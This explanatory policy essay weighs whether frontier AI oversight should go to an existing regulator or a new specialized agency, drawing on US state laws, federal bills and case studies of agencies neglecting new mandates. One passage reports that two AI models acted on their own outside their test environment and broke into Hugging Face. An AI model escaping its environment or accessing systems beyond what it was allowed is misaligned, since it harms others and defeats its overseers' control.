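# Should frontier AI oversight go to an existing regulator or a new specialized agency?

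## What does overseeing frontier AI involve, and who could be given the job?

Frontier AI oversight is the public supervision of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a chemistry experiment. How to regulate such models became a prominent question in 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on it. To carry out such a law, a public body has to read the companies' reports, test the models (or find people who can) and take offenders to court. Lawmakers can give that work to an existing body, such as a financial regulator or a commerce department, or create a specialized agency for it.

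### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier AI in the summer of 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier" in this debate. A frontier model can be one at or beyond the current cutting edge, so that the label passes to newer models as the field advances. It can also be any model above a certain level of risk, which keeps the label even after better models overtake it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the risk-based meaning, defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge definition more feasible, and it is closer to ordinary speech. Under that definition, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at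 a given time, together with the companies that develop them.

A company can't tell from either meaning whether a law applies to it, so legislators use computing power instead. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any foundation model that took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations to train, and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same two figures. A developer can usually work out before training starts whether it will cross the computing threshold. But Toner and Fist expected companies to find creative ways of counting, much as American bank customers split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and they warned that new methods might need less computing power.

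Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from an AI system, through biological, chemical or cyber attack or through loss of human control. California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

In a case of biological misuse, a person with no laboratory training might get a model to explain, step by step, how to make and release a pathogen. In a case of cyber misuse, a criminal gang might use a model to find unknown flaws in a hospital chain's software and write the code to exploit them. Loss of control has a real example, though one far short of a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where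 developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the break-in and reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the EU's AI Act, that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

How much an overseer hears about such cases depends on the wording of the law. California requires developers to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone or does harm on a catastrophic scale, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight, treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident. It also lists help with a cyber weapon among the catastrophic risks. The only cyberattacks in California's definition are those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight,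 which seems to exclude the case of the gang and the hospital chain.

### Six tasks

Anderljung and colleagues grouped oversight into three building blocks: developing safety standards, giving regulators visibility into what developers do, and securing compliance. Dividing it into six narrower tasks is more useful here, because laws assign those tasks separately.

Overseeing frontier AI involves setting standards, which means deciding what precautions developers must take and which models the rules cover. It also involves receiving information from developers, since most of what matters happens inside the companies. California, for instance, requires large developers to submit summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Another task is testing models for dangerous capabilities, preferably before anyone outside the company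 can use them, which takes scientists, computers and access to the models. Oversight can also include approving or blocking releases, through a license that every model needs or an emergency order against one model. Overseers also take reports when something goes wrong, get them quickly to people who can act, and punish breaches, usually with fines.

The table shows how two American states have assigned each task. The New York column is based on a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

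| Task | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Legislature; the Department of Technology recommends updated definitions each year | Legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services writes detailed rules |
| Receiving information | Office of Emergency Services | The new office |
| Testing models | No public body | No public body |
| Approving or blocking releases | No public body | No public body |
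| Handling incidents | Office of Emergency Services; developers report within 15 days | The new office; developers report within 72 hours |
| Punishing breaches | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Both states leave the testing to the developers, who must publish summaries of what they found and of how far outside evaluators took part.

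California divides the work among three bodies, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. Alejandro Camacho and Robert Glicksman, two American law professors, argue in The Regulatory Review's *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority* that lawmakers should allocate authority over each government function separately, because an arrangement that works for financing a program may work badly for permits or enforcement. They also think lawmakers conflate three choices: whether authority is centralized or spread out, whether it overlaps with another body's authority, and whether its holders can act alone or have to coordinate.

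Car exhaust rules are an example of overlapping regulation. US law has let California, with federal permission, set stricter emission standards than the federal ones. The overlap may raise costs for carmakers, but it also provides a safety net if the federal agency does too little. It also lowers the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

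For frontier AI, the argument would go roughly as follows. Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires scientists who are cleared to see secret material, and Toner and Fist point out that government has particular expertise in cybersecurity and nuclear technology. An emergency service already has people on duty at night. Prosecutors know how to build a case that holds up in court. And a company facing a fine might reasonably want someone other than its own examiner to decide on it.

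Dividing the work has a drawback, though, because the tasks depend on one another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on one blueprint for federal oversight, objects that the blueprint lists its obligations without recognizing that some must come before others. The audits, comparable reports and evaluations of severe risks it calls for all rely on methods that do not yet exist. If one body writes the methods and another does the testing, the second cannot start until the first has finished.

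### Five possible homes

An existing regulator is a public body with enforcement powers in another field that takes on AI oversight as an added task. The clearest American example is New York's Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act puts a new AI office inside it, but the department itself has long supervised banks and insurers.

An AI office can also sit inside a host department, a larger department whose leaders control the office's money or decisions. One example is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.

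A specialized agency is a public body that lawmakers create to oversee AI, with its own head, budget and legal powers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have created something close to such an agency, a Board of Frontier Models to oversee how such models are developed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which was a stricter forerunner of SB 53.

Another option is a network, in which many regulators each cover their own area and a coordinator links their work. The European Union oversees most uses of AI this way, through national authorities in the member states and an AI Office in Brussels, which deals directly with the makers of general-purpose models. Networks can be slow to assemble. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but 高 reports that only eight had notified the European Commission of one by March 2026.

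Finally, an industry body can do the daily work under public supervision. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The FRONTIER Act would adapt this model by having the Commerce Department license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check developers' safety work. The department could license only auditors that had shown their independence from the AI industry, so private organizations would do the checking, but the industry would not be policing itself.

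In May 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, drafted a short memo, *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, comparing three places for a new authority. A standalone agency would concentrate expertise and institutional memory, respond more flexibly to fast technical change, and cover problems that fall between older agencies' jurisdictions. It could also be costly and slow to set up, struggle to attract staff, and pull regulation away from agencies that know their own sectors. An office within an existing department would cost less and could borrow the department's expertise and legal authority, but it could end up "overly constrained in perspective by the existing agency's preexisting mission". A White House unit would coordinate the sector agencies as a neutral party, but it could not regulate anyone itself and would have little power over independent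 agencies.

The memo also compared staffing options. Fellows and contractors from industry would cost less than permanent employees and be more up to date, but they would have more conflicts of interest.

This document is a limited guide because it lists things that could happen without giving evidence for any of them, and it covers high-consequence uses of AI in particular sectors rather than frontier models. Others writing that year also left the matter unsettled. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues called the choice between new and existing agencies a very important question but declined to answer it. Toner and Fist proposed a registry of frontier models as a starting point for building regulatory capacity, and accepted either a new agency or an office in an existing department to run it.

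### Mandates and founding missions

A public body's mandate is the set of duties and powers that a law gives it. The legislature names the body, says who appoints its head, lists what it must and may do, and approves its funding. If the body exceeds its mandate, a court can stop it.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would set close limits on the official it puts in charge. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue the main rules through the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and taking public comments. The Under Secretary could raise the law's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model built with less computing power. Funding can also limit an overseer. An earlier House draft would have given CAISI a formal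 basis in law and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), after which CAISI would have had to seek funding again.

A founding mission is the purpose for which lawmakers created an agency, and around which it built its staff, methods and measures of success. The Department of Financial Services exists to keep banks and insurers sound and honest. California's Office of Emergency Services exists to deal with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. A legislature can change either agency's mandate quickly, but its staff and their expertise change much more slowly.

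Those who favor an existing regulator point out that it already has lawyers, investigators, a budget and powers that courts have recognized, while a new agency could spend its first years hiring as the models improve. Those who favor a specialized agency reply that an existing regulator will treat frontier AI as a side task, or see only the kinds of problems it already handles. Both could be right, and the choice would then depend on which problem is worse and which is easier to correct.

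### Where things stood in December 2026

The United States still had no general federal statute on frontier AI. In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on whether government staff or private auditors should do the testing. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Among the states, California's law was in force, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois lawmakers had passed a frontier safety bill, as the Future of Privacy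 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. In the European Union, the Commission had been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers through its AI Office, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The United Kingdom relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no regulatory powers.

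## Why might an agency read a new mandate through its old mission?

When New York's Department of Financial Services takes on frontier AI, most of its staff will still have the training, career paths and targets of bank and insurance supervisors. Mission filtering occurs if they interpret, rank or neglect the new mandate according to the department's founding mission. Several mechanisms could cause this, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

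The best-known account is *Bureaucracy* (1989), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, which draws on studies of the military, the Postal Service, public schools and many other bodies. Wilson argued that each agency builds a culture around its critical tasks. Front-line workers shape much of this culture through what they do, how they do it and what they pass on to others, according to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012). When most of the staff share the culture and warmly endorse it, the agency has what Wilson called a sense of mission. Its managers then need fewer rewards and less supervision, because people want to do the work and know roughly what their superiors expect.

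Wilson describes three drawbacks of an agency's culture in a passage quoted in *Beyond Agency Core Mission* (2016), by the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee. Tasks outside the culture get less energy and money, rival cultures within one agency compete for dominance, and the agency resists new tasks that seem incompatible with its existing ones.

Wilson drew part of this from the sociologist Philip Selznick, whose *Leadership in Administration* (1957) distinguished organizations from institutions. An organization is a tool that its owners can redesign or discard when it stops being useful. It becomes an institution when its members come to value it for more than the job it does, a process Selznick called "infusion with values". A legislature that adds AI oversight to an old agency's duties is treating the agency as a tool, but the staff may not see it that way.

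### Staff from one profession

The US Forest Service is the standard example. Congress set up the national forests to protect water supplies and timber, and laws passed in 1960 and 1976 added wildlife, recreation and other goals. The law professor Eric Biber uses the Service in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) to show how slowly an agency can take up added goals.

In the 1950s, more than 90 percent of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters, and American forestry schools then taught timber management. Between 10 and 15 percent of recruits left during probation. The Service moved the rest from post to post, so they came to see it as their community, and it filled senior positions only from within. Studies in the early 1980s found that employees generally favored timber production over environmental protection, although Biber also cites a smaller study in which district rangers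 balanced the two well.

The classic evidence that training in one field narrows what people notice is an experiment that DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published in 1958. They gave 23 executives from one large manufacturer a long description of a steel company and asked each to name the most important problem facing it. Five of the six sales executives named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives named a problem of organization. The executives were on a training course, so nobody had a departmental budget to defend. But the sample was very small. If department had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a result at least this strong for the sales executives about one time in thirty.

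Later studies cast doubt on the finding. Walsh (1988), in *Selectivity and selective perception*, measured managers' beliefs and entire work histories, then observed how they processed information in a loosely defined decision problem. Walsh found that the managers were not "simple-minded information processors". Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied executives in the field and found that their work experience did not affect which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments.

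*The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) replicated both the 1958 and the 1988 studies and traced their conflicting results to differences in procedure. Managers who were encouraged to identify more problems perceived more broadly. The replication didn't rule out an effect of professional training, though. Most of the links it found between experience and perception were negative, which suggests that a specialist background can lead people to overlook things as well as notice them.

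I would therefore not put much weight on the idea that specialists notice only problems in their own field, and all of this work concerns managers in organizations generally, not regulators with a new statute. But the replication hints at a simple remedy. If people identify more problems when asked for more, a law could require an agency to report separately on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, instead of asking it for the main risks from AI.

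### Careers and measures of success

Career rewards may matter more than beliefs, so an agency can keep pursuing its old mission after many of its staff have stopped sharing it. In a survey published in 1994, Forest Service employees said the agency should focus on goals such as wildlife and recreation, but that its primary goal was actually timber. Biber attributes this partly to the agency's targets. Supervisors judged field staff by their ability to "get the cut out", and planning rules required specific figures for timber but set much vaguer standards for wildlife and scenery.

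The same targets gave the Service little reason to learn about anything else. In the 1970s biologists began to warn that logging old forests in the Pacific Northwest threatened the northern spotted owl, but the Service was slow to gather information about the bird. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the Service and another land agency usually did not do the wildlife monitoring they had planned. Biber thinks earlier information might have prevented or softened the bitter fight over the owl that followed.

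Biber acknowledges rival explanations for the case. The White House and the congressional subcommittees that funded the Service pressed it to cut more timber, and part of its budget came from timber sales. An agency under that much pressure might have neglected owls even with a staff of ornithologists.

Biber's general argument comes from a 1991 model of multitask work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, so it doesn't depend on the Forest Service example. Suppose a legislature gives an agency several tasks and rewards good results with money, wider powers or gentler hearings. The agency then has a reason to do work that makes its other tasks easier and to avoid work that makes them harder. Effort reliably brings credit when results are easy to measure, but good work may go unrewarded when they aren't. Agencies will therefore tend to underperform on goals that are hard to measure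 and conflict with measurable ones.

The prediction holds even if the agency's staff want what the legislature wants and no company has captured the agency, because the legislature can't be sure of this and so rewards what it can observe.

A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the measurement problem. An agency has 100 staff and assigns x of them to a visible task and the remaining 100 − x to an invisible one. It chooses x to maximize the credit it receives:

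a√x + b√(100 − x)

Here a and b stand for how much credit each task brings, and the square roots mean that each extra person adds less than the one before. At the best split, the agency gains nothing by moving one more person in either direction, so the marginal returns are equal:

a / (2√x) = b / (2√(100 − x))

Rearranging gives √x / √(100 − x) = a/b, and squaring both sides gives:

x / (100 − x) = (a/b)²

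With a = 3 and b = 1, the threefold difference in credit is squared to give a ninefold difference in staff, so 90 of the agency's 100 people do the visible task and 10 do the invisible one. A public that values the two equally would want 50 on each. A bigger budget doesn't correct the proportions. If the agency doubled to 200 people, it would assign 180 to the visible task and 20 to the invisible one, still far fewer than the 50 the public wanted when the agency had 100.

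People could see the fines an overseer of frontier AI imposed and the complaints it closed, but not the pathogen that nobody made because a test caught the problem before release. The same reasoning can also favor an existing regulator when the new task helps with the old one. For example, a bank supervisor that worries about cyberattacks on banks has its own reasons to find out what AI models can do.

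### Reputation, courts and wary leaders

An agency's reputation can also tie it to its old mission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is known for protecting investors, although its 1934 statute lets it act "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Lee points out that outsiders hold the SEC to this reputation. When it enforced a law against bribing foreign officials, legal scholars complained that fighting corruption abroad was not its job. An agency that depends on its reputation among investors, banks or consumers takes a risk when it spends effort on something they don't care about.

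Concern for its reputation need not always keep an agency focused on its old mission, since a new mandate can bring a new public. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) cites Wilson's remark that modern agencies face "a fiercely competitive collection of critics" rather than loyal allies. Some of those critics will presumably complain if the agency neglects its new mandate.

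Courts add to the pressure, at least in the United States, because they restrain agencies that overreach much more than agencies that neglect a mandate. Judges strike down rules that exceed the statute, as the Supreme Court did in 2000 when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco. They do not strike down a rule merely because it falls outside an agency's core mission, a phrase that rarely appears in statutes. When Lee wrote, judges still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. By contrast, under a 1985 precedent, courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI may therefore lose in court, while one that barely uses a new AI law will probably never have to defend itself there. Clear drafting can fix the problem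 of overreach but does little about neglect.

Finally, an agency's leaders may not want the new task. Wilson collected cases of agencies resisting or neglecting tasks, contrary to a common theory in economics that bureaucrats try to maximize their budgets and would therefore welcome new ones. The Navy neglected sealift (carrying troops and cargo by sea), and the Air Force neglected airlift. The FBI long resisted narcotics investigations because bank robberies and kidnappings were easier to solve and drug cases carried a risk of corruption and scandal.

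Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, accepts the cases but finds Wilson's reasons incomplete. Wilson said that new tasks threaten an agency's sense of mission, cost money and create chances to fail. Ting replies that it is hard to tell in advance which tasks fit a mission, that a legislature could simply pay the extra cost, and that failure deters nobody unless someone punishes it. These objections are fair. Once an agency has neglected a task, it is easy to say that the task didn't fit its mission.

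In Ting's own model, a legislature decides whether to combine two tasks in one agency. It sets a budget, can't see how the agency spends it, and gives a reward once the results are in. If the agency wants to do less on both tasks than the legislature wants, combining them can help, because the legislature can offer a large reward for succeeding at both. If the agency cares more about one task than the legislature does, combining them lets it divert money to that task, and separate agencies work better. Ting deliberately leaves out any savings from shared expertise, so the model can't settle the choice for frontier AI. But it suggests that an existing regulator's devotion to another task is a stronger reason to create a new agency than mere reluctance.

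### The case for a narrow mission

Many scholars and officials think that an agency should stick to one core mission. Lee takes this view seriously but rejects it as a general rule. To do a task well, an agency needs motivation, expertise and a way to balance the task against its other goals, all of which are easier to get when the task fits its core mission. Lee's example is the regulation of corporate proxy ballots, which shareholders use to vote. The SEC's staff already knew the subject and cared about investors. If Congress had given the job to the FDA, the staff there would have had no relevant knowledge, little interest, and no sensible way to weigh shareholder votes against drug safety.

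Wilson warned that "conglomerate agencies rarely can develop a sense of mission" and that they do few things well as a result. This is a reason not to add AI oversight to a busy regulator's duties, but it would apply equally to a new AI agency that had to prevent catastrophes, protect privacy and promote the industry.

Lee argues that the main drawback of a narrow mission is the gaps it leaves. Lee cites the banking regulators, including the Federal Reserve, which gave consumer protection in mortgage lending a low priority before the financial crisis. Lee accepts that every agency has to set priorities, but objects that they tend to stay the same while the world changes, and that how well a task fits an agency's mission is a poor guide to its urgency.

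Creating a separate agency for each mission has drawbacks too. Agencies with neighboring jurisdictions must negotiate with one another, and they may pay twice for the same expertise. Lee proposes that lawmakers add these costs to the internal cost of making an agency do unfamiliar work, then choose the arrangement with the lowest total. The rule is sound in principle but hard to apply, because nobody has reliable figures for any of the three costs, and Lee doesn't expect precise ones.

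Lawmakers can also try to reduce the obstacles a new task faces inside an agency. Wilson thought tasks outside the core mission needed the special protection of an autonomous unit and a career track that lets the unit's talented people reach high rank. An AI office inside an existing regulator could have both if the law or the regulator's head provided them.

### Neglect, reinterpretation and faithful adoption

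An agency can respond to a new mandate in one of three ways. Neglect is the easiest to detect. The agency assigns few people to the mandate, collects little information and seldom uses its powers, as with the missing wildlife surveys.

Reinterpretation is harder to spot because the agency is busy working on a version of the mandate that suits its old mission. Foresters in the 1960s and 1970s tended to equate wildlife with deer, which benefit from many logging practices, and the Forest Service often used the goal of "community stability" to justify cutting more timber. A financial regulator might similarly read catastrophic risk from AI as a risk of bank failures, and do much competent work on that.

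Under faithful adoption, the agency pursues the new goal as the law defines it, even if the old one suffers somewhat. For example, the SEC vigorously enforced the foreign bribery law despite its critics. By the later 1980s and 1990s, the Forest Service was giving more weight to goals other than timber, partly because it had hired a more varied workforce.

The best evidence comes from decisions where the two missions conflict, since an agency can serve both when they agree. Even then, low effort on the new mission does not prove that the agency is reading its mandate through the old one. The legislature may have withheld the money or quietly preferred the old priorities. The agency may also be following what lawmakers meant at the time. Biber notes that in 1960 Congress may have understood "wildlife" to mean game animals, which would make the foresters' reading faithful until the 1976 law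 called for a diversity of plant and animal species.

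## Which agencies neglected or reshaped a new mandate?

Only a detailed record can separate mission filtering from other causes of neglect, such as lack of money, a weak law or leaders who dislike regulation. Such records exist for the US Federal Reserve, which received power over abusive mortgages in 1994; the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003; and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which took charge of safety in high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

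### The Federal Reserve and abusive mortgages

Congress founded the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, in 1913 to prevent banking panics. By the 1990s its main work was setting interest rates and supervising banks to keep them solvent. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, recounts that consumer advocates were reporting that some lenders charged very high rates and fees on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. Congress responded with the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994, which gave the Federal Reserve a new mandate that had little to do with its main work.

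The Act required extra disclosures, banned certain risky loan terms and gave the Fed power to write further rules, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024). The bans applied only to a narrow class of very expensive loans, but the Fed could write rules against unfair or deceptive practices by any mortgage lender, including companies that no bank regulator supervised.

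For 14 years the Fed made little use of that power. In 2004 it fined Citigroup $70 million for lending violations, but it "only minimally revised the rules", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash. One revision, in 2001, lowered the interest rate at which the Act's restrictions began to apply. Fed staff thought this could bring up to 38 percent of subprime loans under the restrictions. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the new limits, and by late 2005 the restrictions covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans.

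The Fed also chose not to send consumer examiners routinely into the mortgage companies that banking groups owned. Around 2000, Fed governor Edward Gramlich unsuccessfully urged Chairman Alan Greenspan to change this.

The Fed did not issue the broad rule until July 2008. It required lenders offering higher-priced mortgages to check that borrowers could repay from their income and from assets other than the house, and it restricted penalties for early repayment. By then, several of the largest subprime lenders had gone bankrupt. According to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*, the Commission called the Fed's inaction a "pivotal failure" because no other body had the power to set such standards. Only six of the ten commissioners endorsed the final report, but the dates and the 1 percent figure don't depend on their judgment.

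Lack of money cannot explain the delay, because the Fed pays its costs from its own income. A weak law cannot explain it either, since the Fed eventually wrote the 2008 rule under the 1994 Act. The best rival explanation is ideology. Greenspan trusted lenders' self-interest to keep them prudent, and admitted to Congress in October 2008 that he had been wrong to do so. Ben Bernanke, who became chairman in 2006, had the same statute, much the same staff and the same founding mission, and the Fed issued the rule within two and a half years.

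But the timing also fits mission filtering. By 2008 bad mortgages were ruining banks, so the new mandate had become part of the old one. Greenspan (2010), in *Testimony of Alan Greenspan*, told the Commission that the crash instead stemmed from the worldwide spread of securities built on subprime loans and from changes that began in 1989. Even if he is right, that does not explain why the Fed did not use its power.

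The Center for Public Integrity describes how lenders used guidelines from two other federal banking agencies to get around state bans on penalties for early repayment. Those agencies shared the Fed's concern with bank solvency and operated in the same political climate in Washington, so either factor could explain their conduct. But the states had passed the bans in roughly the same period, which suggests that the climate alone did not prevent action. The Fed's case is strong evidence that a well-funded regulator can neglect a mandate for over a decade, but weaker evidence that its founding mission was the reason.

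Congress responded by moving the job to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). *Why Who Does What Matters*, a 2014 law review article by Hyman and Kovacic, traces the CFPB to a 2007 proposal by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, for a commission to check the safety of financial products. Warren did not mind whether the commission was a separate agency or part of an existing one, so long as one body did the work.

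In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau out of duties that seven federal agencies had held. It placed the bureau inside the Federal Reserve, but in most other respects the bureau was a specialized agency. The Fed could not appoint its staff, delay its rules or intervene in its examinations. The bureau drew its money from the Fed instead of asking Congress for it each year, and a council of financial regulators could set aside its rules only by a two-thirds vote.

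### The Coast Guard and FEMA in Homeland Security

The Fed's old mission seems to have crowded out its new one. A new mission can also crowd out old ones, and many people expected this when Congress merged parts of 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006), Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast argued that President George W. Bush gave the agencies new security duties without promising them bigger budgets. They concluded, in a passage that Hyman and Kovacic quote, that this "all but forced" the agencies to take resources from their older mandates.

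The Coast Guard is a good test because it records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on each mission. Congress formed it in 1915 from one service that chased smugglers and another that rescued shipwrecked sailors. It later took on other work, including fisheries patrols, icebreaking and the care of buoys and lights. Its expanded mandate was to protect ports and waterways from terrorists.

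*Coast Guard Programs* (2004), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, compared hours in fiscal year 2003 with the level before the attacks. The table shows the changes.

| Mission | Change in hours |
|---|---|
| Port and coastal security | +1,220% |
| Defense readiness | +518% |
| Intercepting undocumented migrants | +81% |
| Ice operations | +44% |
| Buoys and other aids to navigation | −2% |
| Keeping out foreign fishing boats | −16% |
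| Search and rescue | −22% |
| Domestic fisheries enforcement | −26% |
| Intercepting illegal drugs | −44% |

The Coast Guard spent fewer hours on stopping smugglers and rescuing people, the two missions closest to its origins, even though its budget had grown by 32 percent in real terms in two years and its total hours by 39 percent. New security work absorbed the growth, along with some of the hours previously spent on older missions. Cohen and colleagues' account of unfunded duties therefore fits this agency badly, at least in the early years.

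The shift began before the merger. Before the attacks, about 2 percent of the Coast Guard's resources went directly to port security. By midnight on 11 September, the service had begun a surge that raised the share to about 50 percent, according to its commandant's figures, reported in the trade publication Domestic Preparedness. The Coast Guard was then part of the Department of Transportation and did not move to the Department of Homeland Security until March 2003. GAO told Congress that spring that the Coast Guard had been "rapidly reinventing itself" while still a separate entity. By the end of 2004, after nearly two years in the new department, the share for port security had fallen to about 25 percent.

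Later figures also count against the idea that the host department steadily displaced older work. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) found that hours on homeland security missions were 91 percent above their level before the attacks, while hours on the other missions were 10 percent above it. An estimate based on those figures shows homeland security's share of total hours rising from about 38 percent to 52 percent, so the older missions' share fell even though their hours increased.

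Between 2008 and 2011 the Coast Guard's total hours fell by about 59,000, which it blamed partly on aging ships and aircraft. Port security accounted for roughly 50,000 of those lost hours, while hours on marine safety rose by 40 percent. This suggests that the security priority of its host, the Department of Homeland Security, did not govern every decision.

One reason may be that the Homeland Security Act of 2002 barred the department's head from substantially reducing any Coast Guard mission and ordered the Inspector General to review all of the missions every year. The fall in search and rescue hours by 2003 suggests that the ban did not work immediately. But the figures in the yearly reviews let Congress see which missions were getting less effort. Congress could not easily have learned the same about mortgage enforcement at the Fed.

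A legislature cares more about results than about hours of effort. GAO found that results were stable or better for seven of the eight programs it reviewed, and figures for the eighth were still missing. The Coast Guard saved more than 87 percent of mariners in distress in 2003, against a target of 85 percent, even though its search and rescue hours had fallen. Officials credited better technology, intelligence and tactics, but had little data to prove it.

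Some of the measures would also have been slow to show harm. The Coast Guard judged its fisheries work by the percentage of fishermen it found obeying certain rules. If it inspected fewer boats, that percentage might not change, even if more fishermen on uninspected boats were breaking the rules. An AI overseer that tested fewer models could likewise report an unchanged pass rate.

The hours have their own flaws. Chuck Hill's CG Blog (2015), a specialist blog on the service, objects that they are "undifferentiated", so an hour in a small harbor boat counts as much as one in a large cutter. Part of the enormous rise in port security hours came from new boats. The hours also leave out most inspection and pollution work, which people do largely without ships or aircraft. The Inspector General did not verify the Coast Guard's figures.

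Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the founding-mission theory. An agency nearly ninety years old reordered its work within a day because the country faced an emergency and everyone agreed what it was. The agency's dominant mission at the time mattered more than its founding one, and that mission became dominant much more because of the attacks than because of the new department.

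FEMA's experience after the merger into Homeland Security looks worse but is harder to interpret. President Carter created the agency in 1979 to bring federal disaster programs together, and in the 1990s its director sat in the cabinet. FEMA lost that standing inside Homeland Security, and the department moved many of its programs for preparing states and cities to other offices that gave priority to terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, FEMA was slow to deliver supplies, buses and shelter. In 2006, Congress returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA, barred the department from reducing FEMA's mission, and gave FEMA's head direct access to the president during disasters.

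There are no FEMA figures comparable to the Coast Guard's hours, and poor leadership is a serious alternative explanation for FEMA's failures during Katrina. Its director in 2005 had little disaster experience before joining the agency. FEMA had also handled Hurricane Andrew badly in 1992, when it was independent, then improved greatly under a new director while still independent. State and city officials also made mistakes during Katrina. The merger probably weakened FEMA's preparation for floods, but an independent FEMA with poor leaders might have failed too.

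### Building safety in Britain

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. An independent review by Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommended a new system for overseeing the safety of tall buildings. Parliament adopted one in the Building Safety Act 2022 and placed the Building Safety Regulator inside HSE, which had regulated workplace safety for more than forty years.

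In the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), a member of Parliament reminded HSE's leaders that the government had chosen the agency for its speed, experience and reputation. Sarah Albon, HSE's chief executive, told the committee that the agency already had engineers, scientists, a payroll and long experience of complex hazards. It also had some knowledge of homes from regulating gas safety and asbestos. But she warned that Britain was short of some of the necessary skills.

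The new mandate required work that was unfamiliar to HSE. Albon has told the UK Parliament that HSE usually holds firms to account for managing their own risks without telling everybody how to do it. The Building Safety Regulator, however, had to approve designs before anyone could start building. Developers call this approval "gateway 2", and the legal time limit for a decision is 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one.

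Decisions took far longer. Andy Roe, the regulator's incoming chair, said in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that by October 2025 the median was 43 weeks nationally and 48 in London. A backlog of 91 applications covered about 33,000 homes. The RICS Built Environment Journal, a surveyors' magazine, reported that developers and their backers began to consider projects that did not need the regulator's approval, including data centers. Residents also waited longer for builders to replace dangerous cladding.

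Roe, a former London fire commissioner who was at the Grenfell fire, blamed a process that HSE had designed in good faith. For each application, the regulator assembled a team of building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers, most of whom worked for local authorities or private firms and had other duties. Roe compared this to managing a football team without choosing the players. The regulator allowed itself six weeks to form the team, which used up half the legal time limit for a new building before the assessment began.

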